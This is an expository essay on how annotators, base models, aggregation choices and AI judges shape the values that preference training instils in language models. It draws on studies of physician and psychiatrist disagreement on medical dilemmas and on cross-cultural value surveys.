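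These results support the third premise, since the models differed only in whose ratings they had learned from. But the direction of the results is harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a low score could mean that the tuned model had moved towards a different idea of emotional awareness. People within each group also disagreed considerably, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model tuned on "women's judgement" therefore reflects an average that many women would not share.

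Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings when people disagreed, which happened for about 85% of the answers.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

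Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. Part of the gap could simply come from the number of examples, since keeping every rating gives the model more of them and requiring full agreement discards most. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating while leaving only one rating per answer, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

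The developer's technical choices mattered more here than who the raters were. Switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a different training algorithm reduced it by only 0.020 with the same amount of data. Whether an annotator's judgement reaches the model or is mostly lost can therefore depend on a decision she never hears about.

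### What a reward model learns from the comparisons

Researchers can also examine the reward model directly, before using it to train anything. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied 160,800 crowdworker comparisons that Anthropic published. They used two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with these comparisons and one without. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward.

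The crowdworkers' preference for harmless answers clearly survived training. Before the model was trained on their comparisons, it scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one. Afterwards it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence, which nobody had set as a goal, still raised scores, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

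Single verdicts survived less well. The trained reward model still scored the answer that the human had rejected higher in 26% of the pairs, and in 8% it had agreed with the human before this training but no longer did. GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with the same verdicts. It agreed with the human in 86% of the pairs on which the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of those on which the reward model had done so neither time. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous or noisy comparisons. Ignoring a verdict improves the model if a tired crowdworker clicked the wrong button, but if she saw a harm that most people miss, the model loses the judgement that a varied pool should contribute. A count of disagreements can't distinguish the two cases.

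Auditing the comparisons alone reveals less. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted three training datasets by the main human value in each conversation, using a classifier trained on 6,501 hand-labelled examples. Knowledge and information-seeking dominated, while justice and rights accounted for only 1.76% of Anthropic's data. Obi and colleagues worry that models will handle such rare subjects badly, which is plausible because a reward model has few examples to learn from. But the share for justice and rights was the same among the chosen and rejected answers, and the shares for the large categories barely differed. Since a reward model learns from the difference between the two answers, these figures reflect what people talked about with the chatbot more than what the annotators preferred.

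Another method compares a reward model's scores with opinion surveys. Elle had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. Overall agreement with people varied mostly by model, but the groups ranked in a similar order for all seven. The models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education. Most of Anthropic's annotators, by contrast, had a degree, so a model may resemble a group that had little to do with training it.

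### Why chatbots say "delve"

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that chatbots overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". These words are convenient for tracing annotators' influence because researchers can count them exactly and developers had no obvious reason to teach them.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, from before and after preference training. Each version continued 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020. Use of the adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one, and use of "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version had also learned to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers, so the counts alone don't prove that annotators were responsible.

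The researchers therefore recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where developers often hire annotators, and had them choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that Llama had come to favour. The researchers excluded nearly half of the ratings, mostly because people failed attention checks. In the remaining ratings, participants preferred the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time. In the idealised formula, with an even base and λ at 0.1, that slight preference would lead the model to use the favoured style in 72% of its answers. Annotators could pass on a habit that none of them would notice in themselves, and the same could happen with a slight preference for caution.

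The evidence is mixed, however. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, perhaps because some already associated "delve" with chatbots. It is also unclear why annotators would favour such words. Some commentators have suggested that the words are common in African English, but Juzek and Ward regard that as unproven. Other possible explanations are the annotators' youth and a habit of treating impressive words as a sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text.

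Other research on dialect makes it less likely that models simply pick up their annotators' English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) finds American forms in about 80% of the cases in public preference data where British and American usage differ, although annotators in Kenya or Nigeria might be expected to pull a model towards British spelling. According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), preference training made models less likely to match a user's British spelling in nine of ten model families, and less likely to match an informal style in all ten. One reason may be that annotators who compare answers can choose only between the wordings a model produces.

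Preference training does not cause every habit either. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the spread of the phrase "rather than" in research papers and in models' writing. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from each stage of training, and the phrase was no more common in the final version than in the one from before preference training. Some commercial models use the phrase heavily, but outsiders don't have the intermediate versions that would show at which stage they picked it up.

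### Values that come with the base model

In the formula, the texts a model first learned from affect its answers through π_base, and the annotators' judgement affects them through the reward r. Christian and colleagues found that the texts also affect the reward. Developers normally make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, so the reward model starts with whatever that language model has learned.

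The researchers tested ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. A chatbot might refuse to reply or answer differently each time, and this method avoids both problems. In an earlier test of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

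Christian and colleagues tested whether this held more widely by using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a list that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size by the usual statistical standard. Before any training on people's preferences, the underlying language models already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words.

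The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models became much smaller, and which of two datasets the comparisons came from made little difference. But reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although that team's method was designed to preserve much of the base model.

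This weakens the claim that a model's values come from its annotators, because two developers could hire the same people, ask the same questions and still get reward models with different priorities. The comparisons did pull the models closer together, however, so the claim isn't refuted. Christian and colleagues accept that preference training works well for style, tone and avoiding harmful content, which fits Revel and colleagues' finding of a large effect for harmlessness. The experiments used small models and one-word answers, so they can't show whether a model that favours "Freedom" would leave more medical decisions to the patient. But the gap between the underlying language models tended to grow with size, up to 70 billion parameters.

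### Did the annotators have a judgement to pass on?

The formula also rests on the assumption that each vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion on, and many gave a different answer when asked again months later.

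They looked for the same problem in two public datasets, checking whether an annotator gave similar scores to similar items. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a difference of 15 or more counted as inconsistent. In one dataset, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in the other, 36%. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

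Random answers would mostly dilute the judgement. Suppose forty of the hundred annotators in the chest-pain example have no view and pick at random, twenty each way. For the total to be 60/40, the sixty with an opinion must have favoured hospital by 40 to 20. Their answers alone would give a reward difference of 0.693, but the reward model learns 0.405 from all hundred.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in the dataset on harm, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who cleans the data this way could therefore make a model noticeably stricter without asking anyone whether it should be.

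The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because her scores have little room to differ. Inattention could explain some of the errors, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. The doubt about stable preferences is greatest for difficult questions of value, where critics most want to know whose judgement the model reflects.

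Even the way a question is asked affects the judgement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, sometimes by scoring each answer separately and sometimes by choosing between the two. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched the same student's direct choice in only 60% of cases, or 88% if a tie counted as compatible with either choice. Students agreed with each other to a similar degree in both formats, so a developer who checked only that agreement would not notice the difference.

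### When an AI model gives the feedback

AI judges don't get tired, and they tend to agree with one another. Dsouza and Kovatchev found more agreement among language models than among their human annotators. The models matched people moderately well on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better it was. The models' greater agreement with one another doesn't prove that their feedback is better than people's.

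But models may agree because they learned from similar texts and similar annotators, in which case their agreement would be no more independent than that of seven doctors who used the same textbook. Training on AI judgements would also change what the next model learns. Suppose human annotators split 60/40 in favour of hospital on the chest-pain answers, while AI judges choose hospital 95 times in 100. The difference in reward between the two answers rises from 0.405 to ln(19), or about 2.94. Even with λ at 1, the trained model would then recommend hospital 95% of the time. It would no longer reflect the human annotators' disagreement, though nobody had learned anything new about chest pain. Models already tend to give one consistent answer to dilemmas that divide doctors, and training on their feedback could reinforce that.

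AI judges also bring values of their own. The language models underlying Llama and Gemma already ranked agency and communion differently, so two judges built on them might interpret a principle such as "choose the more caring answer" differently. If the judge is a finished chatbot, the annotators who helped train it also influence its judgements, as do the constitution's authors and the earlier writers Coyne identified. Those annotators may have worked for another company years earlier, on questions unrelated to medicine.

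The overlap between GPT-4 Turbo and the OpenAssistant reward model is consistent with this kind of inheritance. Different teams trained the two models, but Revel and colleagues infer that they share an understanding of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes departs from the crowdworkers'. Replacing the crowdworkers with GPT-4 Turbo would have removed much of that conflict from the data, along with the evidence that some people disagreed.

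### Whose judgement can be traced

Researchers can trace a group's judgement in a model if they control the training. Ali and colleagues could attribute a difference in toxicity to women's ratings because they had trained a matching model on men's. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot, since they have neither the ratings nor the earlier versions of the model. They can compare its answers with those of different groups, but a resemblance might come from the annotators, the base model or the way the developer combined the ratings.

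A single annotator's judgement is practically untraceable. If one of the hundred changed her vote from B to A, the split would become 61/39, and with λ at 0.1 the model would recommend hospital 98.9% of the time instead of 98.3%. No patient could notice the change, and nothing in the model would connect it to her. The people who wrote the original texts are even harder to identify. Christian and colleagues could trace a preference for "Freedom" or "Love" to a family of models, but not to particular documents or writers.

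The influence of the people who write rubrics and constitutions is easier to trace, because their wording is kept. A developer can change "avoids needless alarm" from optional to essential, retrain the model and count how many more patients it advises to stay at home. The developer can test its own choices the same way, including λ, the base model and the rule for combining votes.

AI feedback makes it harder to name the people behind a judgement but easier to test what the judgement depends on. Annotators who compared chest-pain answers two years ago have since left, and many never knew whose model they were training. A developer that has kept its AI judge can rerun it on the same answers with "careful" removed from the principle and see which verdicts change. If the judge still prefers answers that recommend hospital, its caution doesn't depend on that word, and the developer has to look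 for the cause in the rest of the constitution or in the judge's own training.

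## When qualified professionals disagree: medicine and mental health

The second premise of the criticism is that annotators' judgements contain values on which reasonable people differ. Medicine is a demanding test of this premise, because doctors share years of training and much the same evidence. When they still disagree, the cause may be their values, missing information about the patient, or inconsistency, and a developer should respond differently to each.

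Doctors agree fairly well when a question has a factual answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten German physicians mark AI models' answers to questions from medical students' flashcards. Pairs of physicians had an average agreement of 0.612 on whether an answer was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The physicians could see a reference answer, which probably helped. They agreed much less, at 0.208 on a similar scale, on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, where the reference answer couldn't help.

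### Fifty dilemmas without a textbook answer

When facts don't settle a question, many doctors use a framework called principlism. Its four principles are autonomy (patients decide about their own care), beneficence (the doctor does what is best for them), nonmaleficence (the doctor avoids foreseeable harm), and justice (everyone gets fair treatment and a fair share of resources). The principles are deliberately unranked, so two doctors can apply them properly and reach opposite decisions.

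Chandak and colleagues built a test called ValuePrism from 50 cases in which these principles conflict. One concerns a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She might survive, perhaps with grave disabilities. Her parents want everything done, while several staff members think the procedures have become disproportionate. The doctor must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube today and provide comfort care. The law allows both. Each case states what the patient or family wants and why the decision can't wait, so nobody can answer by asking for more information.

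GPT-5.2, an AI model, drafted ValuePrism's cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because medical evidence would have settled the decision. This selection makes ValuePrism good at revealing disagreement about values, but it can't show how often such disagreement arises in ordinary practice.

Twenty-five American physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, chose between two options in each of the 50 cases. Their agreement was only 0.244 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the scale for larger groups. In 24 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

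Chandak and colleagues also put each case to 12 models ten times. They measured how divided the answers were with entropy:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that chose the first option. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if they split evenly. The median entropy over the 50 cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians, the entropy of an 18-to-7 split. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most. Training can produce this kind of consistency even when annotators disagree, though the study can't show that it did so here.

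The models' choices stayed largely consistent when cases were reworded. In a further test of three models, they departed from their usual choice less than 9% of the time after a rewording, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of a phrase that carried a value, such as which treatment the patient preferred, raised this to 23%. When the instructions no longer required a choice, the models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of their responses.

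The physicians' entropy figure, however, measures how much 25 people differed from each other, while a model's measures how much one system's answers vary when it repeats a case. No physician answered the same case twice, so an individual doctor might be as consistent as a model.

### Inferring values from choices

People's choices can differ from the values they profess, so Chandak and colleagues inferred values from the choices themselves. They first labelled each option by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) each principle. Subtracting the second option's labels from the first's gives four differences, Δ, one for each principle. The method then assumes that

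ln[p / (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where p is the chance of choosing the first option and each w is the weight that the person gives to a principle.

Suppose a doctor can either treat a man against his wishes, which promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, or accept his refusal, which promotes autonomy and leaves beneficence unaffected. Compared with accepting his refusal, treatment scores 1 point higher on beneficence and 2 points lower on autonomy. If the doctor gives beneficence a weight of 0.2 and autonomy 0.5, the total is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so she would choose treatment about 31% of the time. The analysis works backwards from all 50 of a doctor's choices to the weights that best fit them. A second formula converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

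The physicians' pooled choices put a weight of 43.7% on autonomy, 28.6% on beneficence, 14.8% on nonmaleficence and 12.9% on justice. Few individual physicians resembled this average, and their weights for autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. Chandak and colleagues also measured how far each model's profile was from the pooled one. Eight of the 12 models were within the distance that included 95% of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, put a weight of only 6.1% to 12.8% on autonomy.

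The eight models within the physicians' range leaned the same way as the four outside it. Gemini 3 Pro gave autonomy the most weight of any model, at 31.2%, yet 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more. Six models gave it less than any physician did. The physicians' range may also be too wide, because each physician's profile is based on 50 single choices and chance will have pushed some profiles far from the average. A second analysis that allowed for this found that four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably lay outside the range.

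The percentages make the gap look larger than it was in practice. Put back through the formulas, they imply that when one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence and nothing else is at stake, the pooled physicians would favour autonomy about 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 35%.

The results also depend on the labels. Eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, and on average, any two of them gave the same label only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all. With the new labels, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only 2. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians than that it differs by undervaluing autonomy.

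### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded chatbots' answers, as annotators do, whereas the ValuePrism physicians chose between treatments. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote the 360 answers in reply to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the rubric, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

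Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer explained a chatbot's limits, to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. But the correlation also falls when the answers are of similar quality, because there are then few real differences between them. The psychiatrists' average scores were all fairly high, between 3.64 and 4.19, and a typical score was about half a point from the average of the three, so they disagreed considerably, but less than a correlation of 0.087 might suggest.

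Scores differed most for answers about hallucinations (0.602 points from the average), suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and least for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.461). Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the worst categories, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher. The difference between suicide and ADHD is small on average, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

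In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different ideas of a good answer. Expert A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed a safe answer even if it offered little else. Expert B wanted the person to seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C thought about the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and wanted it to state its limits.

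Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. Expert C gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A gave high marks if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The two experts disagree about whether an answer must contain the reminder, though they could easily agree on whether it does. Their disagreement is partly a value judgement and partly a factual question about whether reminders protect lonely users or drive them away. The rubric could have determined the score without resolving that question. It described a 4 as having a "clear role statement", and a stricter definition of that phrase would have required Expert A to give lower marks.

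Expert C apparently saw the least potential harm in the answers, since C's harm scores were the highest and the rubric gives a 5 to an answer with "no foreseeable harm". Jafari and colleagues seem to be mistaken in taking these scores to mean that C saw the most. Expert C was not severe on every measure, but C's outlook can still be coherent, because a harmless answer can still fail to explain its limits.

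Three psychiatrists are too few to separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits in using a five-point scale. The interviews also came after the scoring, so the experts' explanations may be neater than the reasoning behind their scores. Some of the disagreement about suicide may have little to do with values. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that clinicians' predictions of suicide were only marginally better than chance, so two equally cautious psychiatrists could still estimate the danger very differently.

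### Disputed grades in HealthBench

In a much larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements from OpenAI's HealthBench test, made by 186 physicians. Each judgement was a yes or no on whether an answer met one criterion, such as seeking context before giving advice. For most answers, two physicians judged each criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

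The researchers then asked what accounted for the variation in these yes-or-no labels. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the identity of the physician for only 2.4%. If the physicians differed in outlook as much as the three psychiatrists did, we might expect their identity to matter far more.

But the 2.4% measures only how lenient each physician was overall. Suppose one criterion is that an answer urges going to hospital when that might be needed, and another is that it avoids needless alarm. A cautious doctor fails more answers on the first, and a relaxed one fails more on the second. If both pass 77% of answers in total, physician identity explains none of the variation in their grades, even though they want opposite things from a chatbot. The psychiatrists' ratings show a milder version of this. Expert C's average was 1.69 points lower than Expert A's for boundaries but about 0.4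 points higher for severity of harm.

Borgohain and Mariathas mention another test that allowed each physician to treat each criterion differently. It halved the share of variation attributed to the criterion. If the half removed reflects lasting differences in how physicians apply particular criteria, those differences account for about 8% of the total variation, more than three times the share attributed to leniency.

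The researchers could not attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to the physician or the criterion. They treat it as a mixture of physicians' particular reactions to particular cases and random inconsistency. But their calculation had no separate term for the answer being graded, so the 81.8% must also include cases where both physicians correctly see that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. A rough calculation from the 22.5% disagreement rate suggests that disagreement other than differences in leniency makes up about 60% of the total variation.

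Missing information explains a little of the disagreement. A separate group of physicians had classified some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when there was no uncertainty, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Two physicians can agree about an answer to an unsettled question because a good answer states that the question is unsettled, and both can see whether it does. They disagreed least on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2% of cases) and most on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the two decisions required to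 answer a one-line message about chest pain.

Even so, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The physician's specialty, which the researchers had to infer, made no detectable difference. Criteria with more evaluative wording led to only slightly more disagreement.

### Values, missing information and noise

The studies differ in what they asked physicians to judge and in how much those physicians knew.

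| Study | What the physicians judged | What they knew | How far they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether exam answers were correct | The question and a reference answer | Kappa of 0.612 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether chatbot answers met a criterion | The conversation, sometimes lacking context | Disagreement in 22.5% of cases |
| Chandak and colleagues | Which of two treatments to recommend | Full case notes, including the patient's or family's wishes | Kappa of 0.244 |
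| Jafari and colleagues | How good chatbot answers were, on eight qualities | A single message from an unknown user | Intraclass correlation of 0.087 to 0.295 |

If a disagreement comes from missing information, supplying the information should end it. Expert B said that psychiatrists have to imagine the person behind the message, and each may imagine someone different. In HealthBench, the disagreement rate was about twice as high in cases with missing information as in other cases. Supplying the information might therefore remove about half the disagreement in those cases, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. Values also affect how a doctor wants the chatbot to handle missing information, since one may want it to ask a question first and another may want it to send the patient to hospital in the meantime.

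A disagreement about values should remain when everyone has the same facts and each doctor has had time to reconsider. ValuePrism meets the first condition by giving its physicians the same case notes, and they still split. Their choices were not mostly random, since 11 of the 25 physicians clearly departed from weighting all four principles equally, when chance would produce one or two. Of these, one gave autonomy 81.3% of the weight and another gave beneficence 63.7%. But the notes left some factual questions open. Two doctors could differ about the premature baby because one expects her to be more severely disabled than the other does.

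Noise is disagreement that would also appear if the same doctor judged the same case again a month later. The most serious weakness shared by the three studies of disagreement is that none asked anyone the same question twice. Research on pathologists suggests that noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite one study in which agreement on borderline breast biopsies was 48%, and another in which pathologists who re-examined such biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists comes from individual pathologists being inconsistent.

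The dispute over boundaries is the clearest case of a difference in values, because Expert C gave the same mark for the same stated reason hundreds of times. Much of the disagreement about emergency referrals could come from missing information, and some from differing levels of caution. The cause of most disagreements in HealthBench is unknown. A developer could learn more by asking the same annotators to mark some cases again after a few weeks, and others with the missing details filled in. Disagreements that persisted through both changes would be the most likely to involve values, particularly if the annotators also gave similar estimates of the risk.

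### What averaging does to two coherent outlooks

Averaging is good at reducing noise, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the psychiatrists' study, the overall intraclass correlation was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of all three. Averaging can also help when information is missing. If each psychiatrist imagines a different user, the average reflects several of the people who might have sent the message.

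When raters have different standards, averaging their scores can produce a judgement that none of them made. Expert A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, so the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, but neither psychiatrist saw the answer that way. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice, which creates a compromise that nobody chose and that may not match any real approach to care.

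A compromise isn't always worse than the positions it lies between. Suppose Expert A scores a cautious answer 5 and a warm one 2, and Expert B does the reverse. If both give a 4 to an answer with some caution and some warmth, that answer has the highest average. Neither expert thinks it is the best, but both think it is good, and a developer could reasonably prefer it to an answer that one of them thinks is poor. The developer should still check that the mixture makes sense as care, because the average doesn't show whether it does.

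Some decisions have no middle option. A doctor either removes a baby's breathing tube or leaves it in, so a developer would have to take a majority vote. Majority votes can produce views that contradict one another. Suppose three doctors consider a man who refuses a life-saving operation.

| | Can he decide for himself? | Should doctors respect a refusal from someone who can? | Should they operate? |
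|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second doctor | Yes | No, not if it costs a life | Yes |
| Third doctor | No, his illness has clouded his judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each doctor's answers are consistent, but a model trained on the majority's answer to each question would learn that the man can decide for himself, that doctors should respect such refusals, and that they should operate on him anyway. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Adding more doctors would not necessarily prevent it, because it arises from combining the answers to each question separately.

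Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, then keeping their ratings under that label instead of merging them. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits people in immediate danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this as easily, because the next user might be in crisis or just curious. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a warning, so that a model acts more cautiously or passes the conversation to a person. But this also favours one side of the disagreement, since Expert B objected that a cautious reply can make someone close the chat.

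### One model as a single medical opinion

Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models' value profiles varied about as much as the physicians' did. They still warn of what they call a deployment monoculture, because a patient normally consults only one model. Suppose 18 of 25 physicians would recommend one treatment and the other 7 would recommend a different one. If patients were spread evenly among those physicians, some would hear each recommendation. If they all consulted the same model, nearly all would hear the same recommendation and would be unlikely to learn from each other that some physicians disagree.

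Variety among doctors is not good in itself. A patient gains nothing from receiving different advice just because a different doctor was on duty. Doctors' differences also don't necessarily reflect what their patients want. Chandak and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model that treats similar cases alike would remove some of this arbitrary variation.

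The case for variety is stronger when patients can use it. Someone who dislikes a doctor's advice can get a second opinion or change doctors, and doctors on the same team can challenge one another. Asking a second model offers less protection. Pairs of the 12 models recommended the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. If the original labels are right, none of the 12 models gave patients' own wishes as much weight as the median physician did.

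Chandak and colleagues suggest that doctors could consult several models with different priorities. Someone would then have to choose the models and decide how much each model's answer should count, which raises the same problems as before about combining outlooks. Steering a single model towards the patient's own priorities would avoid this, but the study did not test whether that works.

An update can also change the advice for everyone at once. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from OpenAI, on the same 50 cases. Its weight for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's and just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 cases. Among human doctors, such a change normally spreads over years, while colleagues argue about it and patients can still find a doctor who holds the older view.

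## Judgements that hold in one culture and not in another

Suppose a doctor learns that an elderly man has a cancer that will kill him within months. In the United States, she would normally tell him first, and tell his daughter only if he agreed. In China, many doctors would speak to the daughter first and let the family decide how much he hears. Both doctors can be competent and kind. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether the news would make his last months worse. But even if they agreed about that, they could disagree about whether the patient or the family should decide what he is told.

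A developer who hired only American doctors as annotators might find that nearly all of them wanted the model to recommend giving a terminal prognosis to the patient first. Inter-rater agreement would be high, and the developer could easily mistake a local norm for a medical fact. A patient's daughter might then ask the chatbot, "The doctor says my father has two months. Should I tell him?" and receive advice based on American norms without knowing it.

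### Comparing models with survey respondents

Researchers usually measure this kind of skew by giving a model questions from an international survey and comparing its answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers often summarise its results on two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first.

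In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built a test called GlobalOpinionQA from questions in this survey and in Pew Research Center polls. The model they tested gave default answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten of the survey's questions. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the models' default answers reflected Western European values, and telling the models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in over 70% of cases.

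In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the same survey to four newer models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Egypt, Kenya, India and Mexico. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between a model's ordinary English answer and the local answers was between 0.31 and 0.37.

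That distance is easy to misread. Suppose a question has four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a country's respondents split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The measure counts how many steps the model's answer is from each respondent's, as a share of the three steps possible. If the model answers "strongly agree", the distance is

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.33.

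Even "agree", the best single answer, has a distance of 0.27. Most of the gap comes from disagreement among the respondents, which no single answer could remove.

Comparing prompts is more informative, because the people and questions stay the same. Translating the questions into the local language moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. Telling GPT-5.4 which country the user came from reduced its distance from local opinion only from 0.343 to 0.336. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, the distance fell to 0.270. The model could predict local opinion more closely than its ordinary answers matched it, at least on religion and gender roles. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

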